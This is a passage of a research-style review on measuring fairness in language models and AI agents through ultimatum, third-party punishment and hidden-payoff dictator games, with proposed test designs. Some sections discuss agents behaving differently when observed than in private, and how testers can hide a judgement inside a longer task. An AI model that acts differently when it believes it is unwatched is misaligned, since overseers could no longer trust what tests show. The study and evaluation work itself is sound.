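DeepSeek's row is incomplete because its data appear to lack one of the four combinations of players. Llama-3.2-3B gave 597 usable answers, but 50 for each of the 16 combinations of players and stakes would make 800. At least a quarter of its answers are therefore missing, and the missing ones may differ from the rest.

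GPT-5-mini behaves almost exactly like the textbook responder, who accepts any positive offer. Mistral's minimum acceptable offer is nearly half the total, which corresponds to an α of about 7, though its answers vary considerably.

Llama-3.3-70B's estimated minimum averages 10% but varies widely with the stakes. When the model plays for itself against another AI, the minimum rises from about 2% at $10 to about 53% at $10,000. In the other combinations, it falls from about 7% to roughly zero as the stakes rise. No fixed α can explain this, because the threshold in Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't depend on the size of the pot and never reaches one half.

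Gemma responds to higher stakes in the opposite way. When it advises a human who faces a human proposer, its estimated minimum acceptable offer falls from about 35% at $10 to close to zero at $10,000. That would make sense for an adviser who thinks fairness is worth giving up a small sum but not a large one.

Whether the proposer is a human or an AI has no consistent effect either. When the models play for themselves, Llama-3.3-70B demands far more from an AI than from a human, while Llama-3.2-3B demands far less from an AI. Both comparisons use the "would" wording, so the switch to "should" can't explain the difference. Since even two models from the same developer differ this way, it is risky to predict one model's behaviour as a responder from another's.

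### Dark personalities and a fixed offer

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) made actual offers to 17 open models of 1 to 20 billion parameters. Every responder faced the same split of €40, with €32 for the proposer and €8 for itself. Each prompt assigned the model one of five levels of the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far someone puts their own interests first at other people's expense. The levels ranged from someone who values fairness and cooperation to someone who ruthlessly exploits others.

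Pooled over all five personalities, the models accepted 80.0% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the human participants. Individual models varied widely, with five accepting every time and one accepting only 19.6% of the time. The 80.0% figure also doesn't measure the models' default behaviour, since every answer in it came from a prompt that assigned a personality.

Acceptance rose from 69% at the lowest level of dark personality to 92% at the middle level, then fell to 75% at the highest. The models' written justifications changed much more steadily, mentioning fairness less and personal gain more as the personality became darker. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models adopted the personality's language without a matching change in their choices. Testers who judge an agent's fairness by its explanations could therefore be badly wrong about its decisions.

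It is unclear whether people show the same pattern. According to the paper's introduction, people with darker personalities accept the unfair split more readily, but according to its results section, they reject it more often.

Acceptance did tend to rise with the dark level in the five models that were given stronger prompts. These prompts told fair-minded responders that they felt compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost, and told ruthless ones that €8 was better than nothing. But such prompts practically dictate the choice, so the result is better evidence that the models follow instructions than that they have a preference.

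In a smaller test with 200 responder decisions per model, GPT-5.1 accepted every offer at every dark level, and GPT-4.1 switched erratically between accepting and rejecting.

*Sparks of Rationality* tested whether putting models in an emotional state before an offer changed their decisions as responders in the ultimatum game. Most models rejected more unfair offers after the researchers induced sadness or disgust, as people did in earlier experiments. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned these effects from published descriptions of the game. So even when a model refuses offers as people do, it may be recognizing the game.

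### Finding out what a refusal is for

People often reject low offers in anger. In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, Rotemberg proposes that responders become angry when a proposer shows less than a minimal level of altruism. Under inequity aversion, responders refuse because they dislike the unequal result, whoever caused it. Researchers have separated these motives in people by changing who makes the offer, what else the proposer could have offered, and what happens to the proposer after a refusal.

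The table shows how five kinds of responder would treat an offer of 20% in each version. In the second column, a random device sets the split, but another person still receives the other 80%. In the third, the proposer's only alternative was to offer nothing. In the last, a responder that refuses loses its 20%, but the proposer still keeps 80%.

| Responder | Ordinary game | Random device | No kinder option | Refusal can't hurt the proposer |
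|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only money | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Values the proposer's money too | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Dislikes being behind (α = 1) | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Punishes unkind proposers | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Follows a rule of refusing low offers | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

#### Offers that nobody chose

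*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) found that people accepted unequal splits more often when a random device set the split than when another participant did. The money was the same either way, so a dislike of unequal results can't explain the difference.

*The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game* (Sanfey et al., 2003) compared human and computer proposers while scanning the brains of 19 responders. Each responder met ten people, then played ten rounds supposedly with them, ten with a computer, and ten control rounds in which the responder received money for pressing a button. The researchers fixed all the offers in advance so that both kinds of proposer offered the same amounts. Half the offers split $10 equally, and the others gave the responder $3, $2 or $1.

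Responders accepted every equal split, but they rejected offers of $1 and $2 significantly more often from humans than from the computer. The comparison is small because each responder received only two offers of each amount from each kind of proposer. A computer also has no use for money, so responders may have accepted its offers because no other person would end up with more than they did. Blount's random device is the better model for testing AI agents because another person still benefits from the unequal split.

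To adapt it, the tester can replace "the other player offers you $20" with "a random number generator has set your share at $20" and leave everything else the same, including the other person who would receive $80. Araujo and Uhlig ran a related comparison of human and AI proposers, but an AI proposer still chooses its offer. Gemma and Mistral demanded somewhat less from an AI than from a person when they advised a human, in line with Sanfey's result, but Gemma demanded more from the AI when it played for itself.

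#### What the proposer could have offered

An offer of 20% seems mean if the proposer could have split the money equally, but it is the kindest offer available if the only alternative was to give nothing. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, used small ultimatum games that gave the proposer few options. How often responders rejected an offer of 8 units for the proposer and 2 for themselves depended on what else the proposer could have offered. Bereby-Meyer and Niederle (2005) cite the experiment as a typical example of results that preferences over the final distribution of money can't explain.

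People also take into account how a split came about. Gary Bolton, Jordi Brandts and Axel Ockenfels found in 2005 that responders considered a lottery with fair odds about as acceptable as a fair result, even though the lottery divided the money unequally.

A tester can give an AI agent pairs of prompts that differ only in the proposer's alternative, such as "The proposer could give you either $20 or $50, and chose $20" and "The proposer could give you either $20 or $0, and chose $20." An agent that rejects only in the first case seems to respond to the proposer's intentions. But the mention of $50 could also raise the agent's idea of a normal offer, so a third prompt should keep the $20 and $50 options but have a coin toss select the $20. An agent that still rejects isn't doing so because the proposer was unkind.

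#### Refusals that cost only the responder

The impunity game, introduced earlier as a control for proposers, is at least as useful for responders. If the responder refuses a share s, it gets nothing, while the proposer still keeps 1 − s. The responder is then behind by 1 − s, so its utility in Fehr and Schmidt's formula is −α(1 − s). Accepting gives it s − α(1 − 2s), which is higher by s(1 + α). An inequity-averse responder therefore never refuses a positive offer in this game, however large its α.

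*Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports that participants rejected unfair offers 33.3% of the time in the ultimatum game and 6.5% of the time in the impunity game. Proposers didn't know which game they were playing, so the offers were similar. Most of the rejections therefore seem to depend on the responder being able to affect what the proposer gets, though anger could still be the reason responders want to affect it.

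Other experiments found far more refusals in the impunity game. In work that Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues published in 2009, about 40% of participants rejected unfair offers. These refusals can't enforce a fairness norm on the proposer, who loses nothing. *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game* interprets them as a message that the responder won't take part in an unfair exchange.

In the AI version, the prompt needs only one change, to "If you refuse, you get nothing and the other player keeps $80." The tester should run it twice, telling the proposer about a refusal in only one of the runs, because a refusal can't send a message if the proposer never learns of it. An agent that refuses in private, when only it loses money, is probably following a rule or repeating what people do in the ordinary game. It may also have misread the new rule, which a comprehension question would reveal.

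Neither Araujo and Uhlig nor Ferraz and colleagues included a random device, varied the proposer's alternatives or ran an impunity version. Their results show which models refuse, or say they would refuse, but not why.

An AI's refusal takes away the proposer's money, which is enough for the tests above, whether or not it has the social meaning of a person's refusal. Niszczota and Antoniou present the argument that a machine's rejection lacks social meaning because it isn't an act of norm enforcement, although their American raters found it no less appropriate than a person's.

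### Agents that accept everything

GPT-5-mini stated a minimum of 0.2%, and GPT-5.1 accepted €8 out of €40 every time. Both results look like pure self-interest, and they limit how much these models dislike being behind (α). A model that accepts a share s can't have an α above s/(1 − 2s), if it values money normally. Accepting 20% limits α to one third, while accepting 1% limits it to about 0.01. GPT-5.1 only saw the 20% offer in this experiment, so we don't know whether it would also accept €1.

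If an agent accepts every offer, we learn much less about how it treats other people. A generous responder accepts low offers as readily as a greedy one, because refusing would destroy the proposer's share as well as its own. Ferraz and colleagues even code acceptance as the "prosocial" choice. An agent might also accept everything because its developers trained it to be agreeable, or because it memorized the textbook answer.

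Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that people dislike being behind at least as much as being ahead would remove much of this ambiguity. Under that assumption, an agent that barely minds being behind also barely minds being ahead, so it gives nothing as a dictator. But the assumption may not hold for a language model. When Llama-3.3-70B plays for itself against a human with $10 to divide, it offers nearly everything as a proposer but demands only about 7% as a responder, so its low demands would be a poor guide to its offers. A dictator game can help distinguish a greedy responder from a generous one if the agent has passed the test of choosing $20 over nothing.

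An agent that accepts a low offer in a one-shot game may still refuse one when refusing could benefit it later. To test this, the tester can reuse the design of the human experiment in which future proposers either see a responder's record or don't. A strategic agent accepts $10 when its record is hidden, and may refuse it when a reputation for toughness would bring better offers. An agent that accepts in both conditions leaves its principal open to exploitation, a danger that Ferraz and colleagues raise for automated negotiation.

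## Testing whether the agent pays to punish unfairness to others

A responder who rejects a low offer may only be reacting to its own treatment. The third-party punishment game removes that motive, because an observer (player C) decides whether to pay to reduce player A's money after seeing how A treated player B. An observer who pays in a one-shot, anonymous game is willing to give up money to enforce a norm, but it might still be unfair when it divides money.

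### How people punish as observers

In *Third-party punishment and social norms*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) ran this game with 66 students in Zurich, 22 in each role. A could give B up to half of 100 points, in steps of 10. Before learning A's choice, C stated how many of C's own 50 points to use against A for each possible gift. Each point C used took three points from A. The instructions called these "deduction points" and did not use the word "punish".

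About 60% of the observers punished at every gift below half. They spent an average of 14 points on a dictator who gave nothing, and the amount fell steadily to almost zero for one who gave half. A dictator who gave nothing therefore lost 42 points and kept 58, slightly more than the 50 from an equal split. Carpenter and Matthews point out in *Norm Enforcement* that selfishness may have stayed profitable only because there was a single observer. Researchers still disagree about how often people punish unfairness to others outside the laboratory.

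A further experiment with 92 participants compared how much recipients and outside observers punished unfair dictators. For each 10 points that a dictator's gift fell short of half, the recipient spent about 4.5 points on punishment, while an observer spent about 2.1. An agent's refusals in the ultimatum game, where it is the victim, are therefore a poor guide to what it would pay to punish unfairness to a stranger.

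### Why a punisher may not be fair

Unlike a fair dictator, who gives money to another player, a punisher pays to reduce another player's payoff, and the victim gains nothing. An agent that values everyone's payoff would never punish in this game, because each point it spends destroys three more. So an agent that refuses to punish may still be intrinsically fair.

Some people who behave selfishly also punish selfishness. Fehr and Fischbacher had participants play a prisoner's dilemma and then let them punish a player from another group. Of the 31 participants who had cooperated, 21 punished a player who had defected against a cooperator. Six of the 15 who had defected did the same.

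Envy is another possible motive. C starts with 50 points, so it is behind any dictator who keeps more than half. With three players, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives each of C's two comparisons half the weight. Suppose A keeps all 100 points. If C spends one point, its shortfall against A shrinks by two and its lead over B shrinks by one, so its utility changes by

−1 + α + β/2

C punishes if α + β/2 is above 1. Since β is below 1, an observer who doesn't mind being behind (α = 0) never punishes. So in this model, an observer punishes largely because it has less than the dictator.

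Giving C more money than A removes this motive. If C starts with 150 points, spending one point increases its lead over A by two and reduces its lead over B by one. The change in utility is −1 − β/2, which is always negative, so the formula can't explain why an agent would still pay to punish.

The human evidence suggests that envy doesn't fully explain the punishment. In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, the observer had 40 points, while two players who had both defected had 25 each. Five of the 24 observers still punished defectors despite being ahead. That is a small number, and two of the 24 also punished a player who had cooperated with a defector.

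### Four language models as observers

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared people and language models in this game, using 1,159 adults and 4,068 model agents. In the main task, A split 30 points with B, keeping between 15 and 20. The observer had 10 points and could pay a stated cost of 0 to 9 points to reduce A's earnings to zero. Each of the six splits appeared with each of the ten costs, giving 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players.

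The 4,068 agents came from only four models (GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1), so for claims about language models in general, the sample size is closer to four. Each model role-played all 1,017 people in the main experiment, using prompts that gave each person's age, gender and scores on five psychological scales, including one for sensitivity to injustice against others.

All four models punished more often than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished half the time, a model with 12 times their odds would punish about 92% of the time. DeepSeek-V3's coefficient was so large that the model must have punished almost every unfair split.

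People punished more as the split became more unfair. The models rarely punished a 15:15 split, punished heavily at 16:14, and punished only slightly differently from there up to 20:10. This pattern counts against envy as the motive, because the observer had less than A even after an equal split. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an observer with α = 1 and β = 0 would pay up to one point to punish a 15:15 split and up to three points to punish a 20:10 split, with no sharp jump between 15:15 and 16:14.

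A wish to make A and B more equal doesn't explain the punishment either, because punishment never narrows the gap between them in this design. At 16:14, punishment turns a two-point gap into a 14-point gap in B's favour. At 20:10, the gap is 10 points before and after. The models therefore seem to have been enforcing a rule about what A should do.

### Sensitivity to cost

An observer who values its points should punish less as punishing costs more. Liu and colleagues found this in people, even though each point was worth only 0.01 yuan and punishing cost at most about one US cent. People's odds of punishing fell by 55% for each increase of roughly three points in the cost.

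The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether an observer would punish, then estimated how much the cost of punishing and the observer's reported emotion contributed to its predictions. In the table, a negative number for cost means that a higher cost made punishment less likely, and a positive number for emotion means that stronger negative feelings made it more likely.

| Observer | Influence of cost | Influence of reported emotion |
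|---|---|---|
| People | −0.29 | 0.19 |
| o3-mini | −0.23 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.18 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.09 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | +0.14 | 0.08 |

The two models that reason before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to cost most like people did. GPT-3.5 punished more as the price of punishing rose. It may have treated a high price as a sign that the offence was serious, or misidentified who had to pay. Either way, its punishments aren't evidence that it was willing to make a sacrifice.

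If raising the cost of punishment barely changes how much an agent punishes, the agent may care so much about the norm that it would give up almost any number of points to enforce it, or it may not value the points at all. In the second case, even slight disapproval of A would be enough to make it punish. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that models have no real stakes and suggest this may make them enforce norms more rigidly. High punishment that barely responds to cost is therefore weaker evidence of commitment to the norm than it appears.

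### Emotion or a learned rule?

In the main experiment, people and models rated how they felt after seeing the split and again after making their choice. They gave one number for how positive or negative the feeling was and another for its intensity. The more negative the first rating, the more often the observer punished. After unfair splits, the correlation was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, compared with −0.19 for people.

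Punishment fell when the researchers removed the request for emotion ratings, so asking for them had made punishment more likely. This effect was larger in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about the same in o3-mini as in people. But the people in this comparison saw splits that were much more unfair than those the models saw, with recipients getting between 10% and 23% of the money, so the effect sizes aren't directly comparable.

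Liu and colleagues conclude that emotion-like states guide the models' decisions. They argue that the experiment rules out the possibility that the models are merely repeating a link between emotion and punishment from their training text.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned a rule from human writing, such as "punish unequal splits", and the request for ratings made them more likely to apply it. A model that has just rated its feelings at −60 has described the split as bad. In human writing, people who are angry about an injustice tend to act on it, so punishing is the more natural continuation. This explanation requires no internal state beyond the one that predicts text.

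The jump at 16:14 fits a fixed rule better than a feeling that grows with the unfairness. The researchers compare it to a "correct-answer" bias, in which models fall back on a learned rule and barely adjust it to the details. But a fixed rule can't fully explain the behaviour of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which also responded to cost.

The researchers asked 66 people to solve simple sums instead of rating their emotions, and this didn't change how often they punished. They report no such control for the models. A tester could give models the sums, and in another version ask them to rate how unequal the split is from 0 to 100. If that rating raises punishment as much as the emotional one does, drawing attention to the unfairness is enough to explain the increase, without assuming an emotion.

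This dispute has limited bearing on telling strategic from intrinsic fairness. Neither a feeling nor a rule raises the agent's payoff in a one-shot game, so neither is strategic. The tester still needs to know whether the victim's share influences punishment at all.

### Adapting the game for an AI agent

The game should be one-shot, with a fresh conversation for each decision. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) uses a public goods game in which an agent can pay one token to take three from another member of its group. The punisher may recover that token if the group then cooperates more, so the punishment could be strategic.

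Like the Zurich instructions, the prompt should avoid the word "punish". It should also present keeping the points as an equally normal choice, because an agent may assume it is supposed to use any option the prompt describes.

#### Separating unfairness, cost and damage

The tester should combine every level of unfairness with every cost of punishing, as Liu and colleagues did, but keep A's loss constant. In their design, punishment always took everything A had, so the penalty grew with the unfairness, from 16 points after a 16:14 split to 20 after a 20:10 split. A fixed deduction of, say, 12 points would separate the two.

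The grid should also include equal splits. An agent that pays to punish an equal split is not enforcing a norm of equal sharing, and may instead be envious, confused, or inclined to use whatever option the prompt offers.

The no-victim control removes B from the game. A wins 80 points in a lottery, and C can still pay to reduce them. If C pays as often as it does when A takes the points at B's expense, its payments are not a response to how A treated B.

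#### Compensation as an alternative

In the ordinary game, the observer, C, can respond to unfairness only by taking points from A. The tester can add the option of helping B, so that each point C spends either takes three from A or gives three to B. An agent that punished A before but now compensates B cares at least partly about B's share. One that still punishes A puts more weight on A's conduct or on reducing A's lead.

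The table shows what different observers would do when A keeps 80 points and gives B 20. C has 50 points, except in the version where it has 150.

| Observer | Ordinary game | C is the richest | No victim | Can also compensate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only points | Keeps points | Keeps points | Keeps points | Keeps points |
| Dislikes being behind (α = 2, β = 0.3) | Punishes | Keeps points | Punishes | Punishes |
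| Values everyone's points | Keeps points | Keeps points | Keeps points | Compensates |
| Enforces a sharing norm | Punishes | Punishes | Keeps points | Punishes |
| Uses any option offered | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes | Does either |

The observer in the third row values each point another player gets at 0.4 of a point of its own, so giving B three points is worth 1.2 points to it, more than the 1 point it gives up. In the ordinary game, it makes the same choices as an observer that wants only points for itself. A tester who offered only punishment would therefore miss the agent in the table that best fits the definition of intrinsic fairness.

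#### Estimating a demand curve

A demand curve shows how often the agent punishes at each price. For a given split, a tester can fit it with

log-odds of punishing = a − k·c

where c is the cost, a measures how inclined the agent is to punish when it's free, and k measures how strongly cost discourages it. The agent punishes half the time when c = a/k, which serves as an estimate of what it is willing to pay.

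Two agents with a = 2 both punish 88% of the time when punishing costs nothing. If one has k = 0.5, its rate falls to 8% at a cost of nine points, and its willingness to pay is four points. If the other has k = 0.02, its rate is still 86% at nine points, and the formula gives a willingness to pay of 100 points, far more than the 10 an observer would have in the game by Liu and colleagues. Because that figure is extrapolated beyond any price the observer could pay, the tester would need to raise the prices and the observer's endowment until punishment falls below half, or conclude that the agent isn't weighing the cost.

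Each split needs its own curve, because a single line through all the splits would hide a jump like the one at 16:14. If willingness to pay rises from two points at 16:14 to six at 20:10, the agent is weighing how unequal the split is against the price of punishing. If willingness to pay is the same at every unequal split, the agent is probably applying a rule that depends only on whether the split is equal.

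The tester can check whether the agent values the points by adding a purchase that affects nobody else. The agent can pay c points for a voucher worth five points. An agent that wants points should buy the voucher at any price below five and refuse it at any price above. If the agent does this reliably but still pays nine points to punish, it is giving up something it values. If it also buys the voucher at nine points, the tester can't infer anything about fairness from a flat demand curve for punishment.

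When the agent works for a principal, the principal pays for the punishment. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to language models enforcing fairness as second movers, but their experiment covered rejections of offers made to the principal, so it doesn't show that principals would accept an agent spending their money to punish someone who wronged a stranger. The tester should therefore run the game with the agent's own points and with the principal's, and ask the agent what it believes the principal would want.

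### Punishing to look trustworthy

Punishment that earns nothing within the game may still benefit the punisher later. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) argue in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness* that people who punish selfishness show others that they are not selfish themselves. If this attracts better partners, they may earn back the money they spent on punishing.

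The test had two stages. An observer first decided whether to pay to punish someone who had refused to share. A new player, the chooser, then decided how much money to entrust to the observer, knowing whether the observer had punished. The experimenter tripled this money, and the observer decided how much to return. Choosers sent 16 percentage points more of their money to punishers than to non-punishers, and punishers returned 8 percentage points more of what they received than non-punishers did.

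In another condition, observers could also share money with someone in a separate decision. Sharing was the better signal, and choosers sent 37 points more to observers who shared. The proportion of observers who punished fell from 41% to 30%, as the theory predicts if some people punish partly for their reputation.

In the compensation test, an agent that stops punishing when it can help the victim may care about the victim, or it may expect helping to make it look better than punishing would. The tester can distinguish these motives by running the test again, with and without the option to help, and guaranteeing that nobody will learn what the agent did. An agent concerned only with its reputation should then keep its points.

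*Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated Jordan's punishment experiment with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agent could pay $2 to take $6 from a player who had kept all of their $10. With no assigned personality, GPT-4o punished every time. To reproduce human variation, the researchers gave the agents different personalities and asked them to reason about the other player's character. Choosers then sent punishers 9 points more than non-punishers, and punishers returned 10 points more.

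Cross and colleagues also added a private condition, in which the observer knew the chooser would not learn of the observer's decision. Punishment fell from 64.8% in public to 48.9% in private. They attribute the 16-point difference to reputation and take the remaining punishment as evidence of a strong intrinsic motivation.

The difference is good evidence that the agents responded to being observed. The private rate of 48.9% is much harder to interpret, because the prompts stated each character's "cooperation tendency" along with traits such as "altruistic" or "focused solely on personal gain", and the agents described their approach to fairness before deciding. That rate may mostly reflect how many characters the researchers wrote as cooperative. The same problem affects the finding that punishers returned more money, since the same character description could lead an agent both to punish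 and to return more.

The experiment does show how to run the test on an agent without an assigned personality. The tester compares how often the agent punishes in public and in private at several prices, because if it already punishes every time at $2, an audience can't increase the rate. Punishment that disappears in private is strategic, at least in the sense that the agent expects to gain from being seen.

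An agent that punishes unfairness in private could still be following a habit that began as a signal. Jordan and colleagues suggest that people's signalling motives may carry over into anonymous games, where a signal is useless. Language models could acquire a similar habit in training if human raters prefer answers that condemn unfairness. Someone could also always read the model's answer, even when the prompt promises privacy. A tester can make the judgement less conspicuous by placing it inside a longer task. During that task, the agent can give up some of its own tool calls to cut the budget of another agent that has shortchanged a third, and no one asks it to comment.

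## Testing whether the agent avoids learning about harm to others

An agent may share fairly whenever it can see who would lose, but take the larger sum when it can't see this and make no effort to find out. The hidden-payoff game can detect this behavior, unlike the games so far, which tell the agent how each choice affects the other player.

### A dictator game with a free button

In the experiment by Dana and colleagues, a dictator chooses between two options. Option A always pays the dictator 6 and option B always pays 5. The other player gets either 1 or 5, depending on the option and on which of two equally likely versions of the game they are playing. The table gives the dictator's payoff first.

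| | Interests conflict | Interests align |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 6 and 1 | 6 and 5 |
| Option B | 5 and 5 | 5 and 1 |

In the full-information version, dictators know that interests conflict. In the hidden version, they see only their own payoffs, but they can click a button to reveal the other player's. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that 44% of participants in the original study chose without clicking, close to the average in later studies.

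Dana and colleagues conclude that many people who choose fairly under full information do so mainly because they "intrinsically dislike appearing unfair", to themselves or others. Despite the word "intrinsically", this isn't intrinsic fairness, because someone who only dislikes appearing unfair doesn't mind the other player getting 1 instead of 5, as long as they can avoid knowing about it. If a player stops choosing fairly when they can avoid learning the other player's payoff, concern for that payoff didn't produce their fair choices. Those choices weren't strategic either, because clicking to reveal the payoff doesn't change the dictator's pay.

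### Who should click

In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a dictator who knows that interests conflict gets a utility of 6 − 5β from option A and 5 from option B, and so prefers B when β is above 0.2. This threshold is lower than the 0.5 in an ordinary dictator game because giving up 1 here gives the other player 4 more. A player with β = 0.3 therefore chooses fairly here but not in the ordinary game. When interests align, A is better for both players.

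Without clicking, the dictator expects an average utility of 6 − 3β from A and 5 − 2β from B. Since β is below 1, A is the better blind choice. A dictator who clicks, and has β above 0.2, can choose B when interests conflict and A when they align, for an average of 5.5 − β/2. The gain from clicking is therefore

2.5β − 0.5

which is above zero exactly when β is above 0.2. Everyone who would choose B when informed has a reason to click. With β = 0.6, the information is worth as much as one extra unit of money. A player with β = 0.1 would choose A whatever the button revealed, so has no reason to click.

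If a player chooses B under full information but takes A when the payoffs are hidden, without clicking to reveal them, a stable dislike of being ahead can't explain both choices. An ordinary dictator game doesn't test for this inconsistency.

### Measuring the effect of not knowing

Suppose a tester randomly divides 200 players into two groups of 100, and interests conflict for all of them. In the informed group, 70 choose fairly (option B). In the other group, where players can choose whether to reveal the payoffs, 60 reveal them and 50 of all 100 choose fairly. Being able to avoid the information reduces fair choices by 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 33 points.

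*Expressive voting versus information avoidance* makes the same comparison in experiments on climate change. When interests conflicted, participants in every setting made fewer selfish choices if they could see the effects on others from the start.

Comparing the players who clicked with those who didn't mostly measures selection, since people who intend to be fair are more likely to click. If 48 of the 60 revealers and two of the 40 non-revealers chose fairly, the rates would be 80% and 5%, a difference of 75 percentage points. In a group where 60 fair players always click and 40 selfish players never do, the difference would be 100 points, even though 60 of the 100 would choose fairly with or without the button.

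Selection can also occur when all the answers come from one language model. If its written reasoning mentions the other player early in some runs, those runs may be more likely both to reveal the payoffs and to end in a fair choice. The tester should therefore still compare all runs of the full-information version with all runs of the hidden version.

Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, ran the comparison in five studies. Under full information, 32 to 39% of participants chose selfishly when interests conflicted. Hiding the payoffs raised this share by 20 to 28 percentage points in four studies and by a statistically insignificant 7 points in the other.

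In that last study, about 54% chose option B when interests conflicted, but only 35% of participants had clicked, so roughly a fifth must have chosen B without knowing that it helped anyone. Grossman and Hua describe people who avoid the information to commit themselves to a generous choice, but say this is rare. Confusion may be the more common reason. Testers should report choices of B made without clicking separately instead of treating all avoidance as selfish.

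### Self-image, selfishness and inattention

The leading explanation for why people avoid the information is that they want to think well of themselves. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, model a person who learns about their character from their own choices. This person learns that they are selfish if they take option A after seeing that it leaves the other player with 1, but if they take A without looking, they can still believe they would have chosen fairly had they known.

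Ignorance can work as an excuse even when nobody is watching. *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans* compares a person who uses this excuse to two selves at different times, the later of whom remembers the decision imperfectly. According to Grossman and Hua, ignorance seems valuable enough that some people stay ignorant even when it costs them money.

People may also fail to click because they are confused or not paying attention. Exley and Kessler tested this in six studies with 6,421 participants by keeping the game the same but changing who received the money. In one control condition, both payoffs went to strangers, so the decision-maker had no selfish choice to excuse. Between 41% and 56% of participants still avoided the information, compared with 62% to 73% in the ordinary game. Exley and Kessler attribute the difference, which is only 14% to 34% of the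 avoidance, to image concerns.

One study also included a self/self placebo, in which the decision-maker received both payoffs. In total, either option A pays 7 and option B pays 10, or A pays 11 and B pays 6. Someone who clicks to see which case applies can always choose the larger total and earns 10.5 on average, while someone who takes A blindly earns 9. With the study's small stakes, clicking was worth 15 cents on average. All participants had answered comprehension questions correctly, yet 55% didn't click. They had no moral reason to avoid the information, so inattention, confusion or laziness is a more likely explanation.

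The layout of the choice had an even larger effect. When participants could choose A or B only after deciding whether to reveal the payoffs, avoidance in the ordinary game fell from 65% to 21%.

Image concerns may explain even less than Exley and Kessler estimate. A player with β = 0.1 has no use for the information in the ordinary game but can earn money from it in the placebo, so this player may click less in the ordinary game even with no self-image to protect. In the study with the placebo, 39% chose selfishly under full information. If selfish players never clicked, and 55% of the others didn't click because they were inattentive, 73% would avoid the information, compared with the 65% who actually did. Selfish players may sometimes click out of curiosity, so this doesn't refute the self-image account, but selfishness and inattention could produce a lot of avoidance without image concerns.

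### A preregistered test on a language model

Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, preregistered a version of the game for a language model and predicts that the model won't avoid information to excuse selfish choices, because it lacks the self-image that people protect.

The model plays the full-information version, the hidden version and a self/self placebo. Two exploratory versions change the order of events. One offers the information earlier, and the other first asks the model what people did in a previous study. The model plays each version under six sets of instructions, which Hua calls reasoning frames.

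| Frame | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| Literal compliance | Complete the task, with no criteria beyond those it requires |
| Payoff maximisation | Choose the option that earns the decision-maker the most |
| Norm compliance | Choose the option that best fits widely accepted norms of fairness or ethics |
| Norm ambiguity | Consider that several norms may apply and that it may be unclear which |
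| External evaluation | Assume that observers will judge the decision and record their judgment, with no consequences |
| External evaluation with human data | Take into account how people judged informed and uninformed choices |

None of the frames specifies whether the model should reveal the payoffs, but two of them nearly determine its choice once it knows the payoffs. A model that obeys the payoff frame always takes option A, so hiding the information can't make its choices more selfish. This frame is therefore useful as a control with a known preference, but poorly suited to testing whether the model uses ignorance as an excuse for selfish choices.

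Hua plans 40 runs for each combination of frame and condition. If every planned comparison shows a difference of less than 10 percentage points, Hua will stop collecting data. If any difference is larger, or the pattern is unclear, Hua will add another 40 runs. Hua will treat the results as evidence of moral wiggle room only if the model both reveals the payoffs less often in the conflict game than in the placebo and chooses selfishly more often when the payoffs are hidden than when they are shown. Both differences must be at least 10 points.

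No results appear to be public as of early October 2026. The study's registry entry, which Hua last updated in April, lists it as "in development" with a planned end date of 31 December 2026.

#### Why both patterns are necessary

The table shows how five kinds of agent would behave if the placebo adds the two payoffs together, as in Exley and Kessler's study. In the hidden game, interests turn out to conflict.

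| Agent | Choice when payoffs are shown | Clicks in the hidden game | Choice in the hidden game | Clicks in the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only its own money | Selfish | No | Selfish | Yes |
| Values the other's share (β = 0.3) | Fair | Yes | Fair | Yes |
| Uses ignorance as an excuse | Fair | No | Selfish | Yes |
| Inattentive, but fair when informed | Fair | No | Selfish | No |
| Selfish, but always gathers information | Selfish | Yes | Selfish | Yes |

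Only the agent that uses ignorance as an excuse shows both of Hua's patterns, clicking less in the hidden game than in the placebo and choosing more selfishly when the payoffs are hidden. The agent that wants only its own money also clicks less in the hidden game than in the placebo, where the information is worth something to it, but hiding the payoffs doesn't change its choice. The inattentive agent becomes more selfish when the payoffs are hidden, but it doesn't click in the placebo either.

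But a mixture of motives can produce the same results as this agent. Suppose that in 40 of 100 runs the model acts only to increase its own money, in 30 it gives weight to the other's share, and in 30 it is inattentive and doesn't click, but chooses fairly when informed. It clicks in 70 runs of the placebo and 30 of the hidden game, and it chooses fairly in 60 runs when informed and 30 when not. Both patterns appear, even though the model never used ignorance as an excuse.

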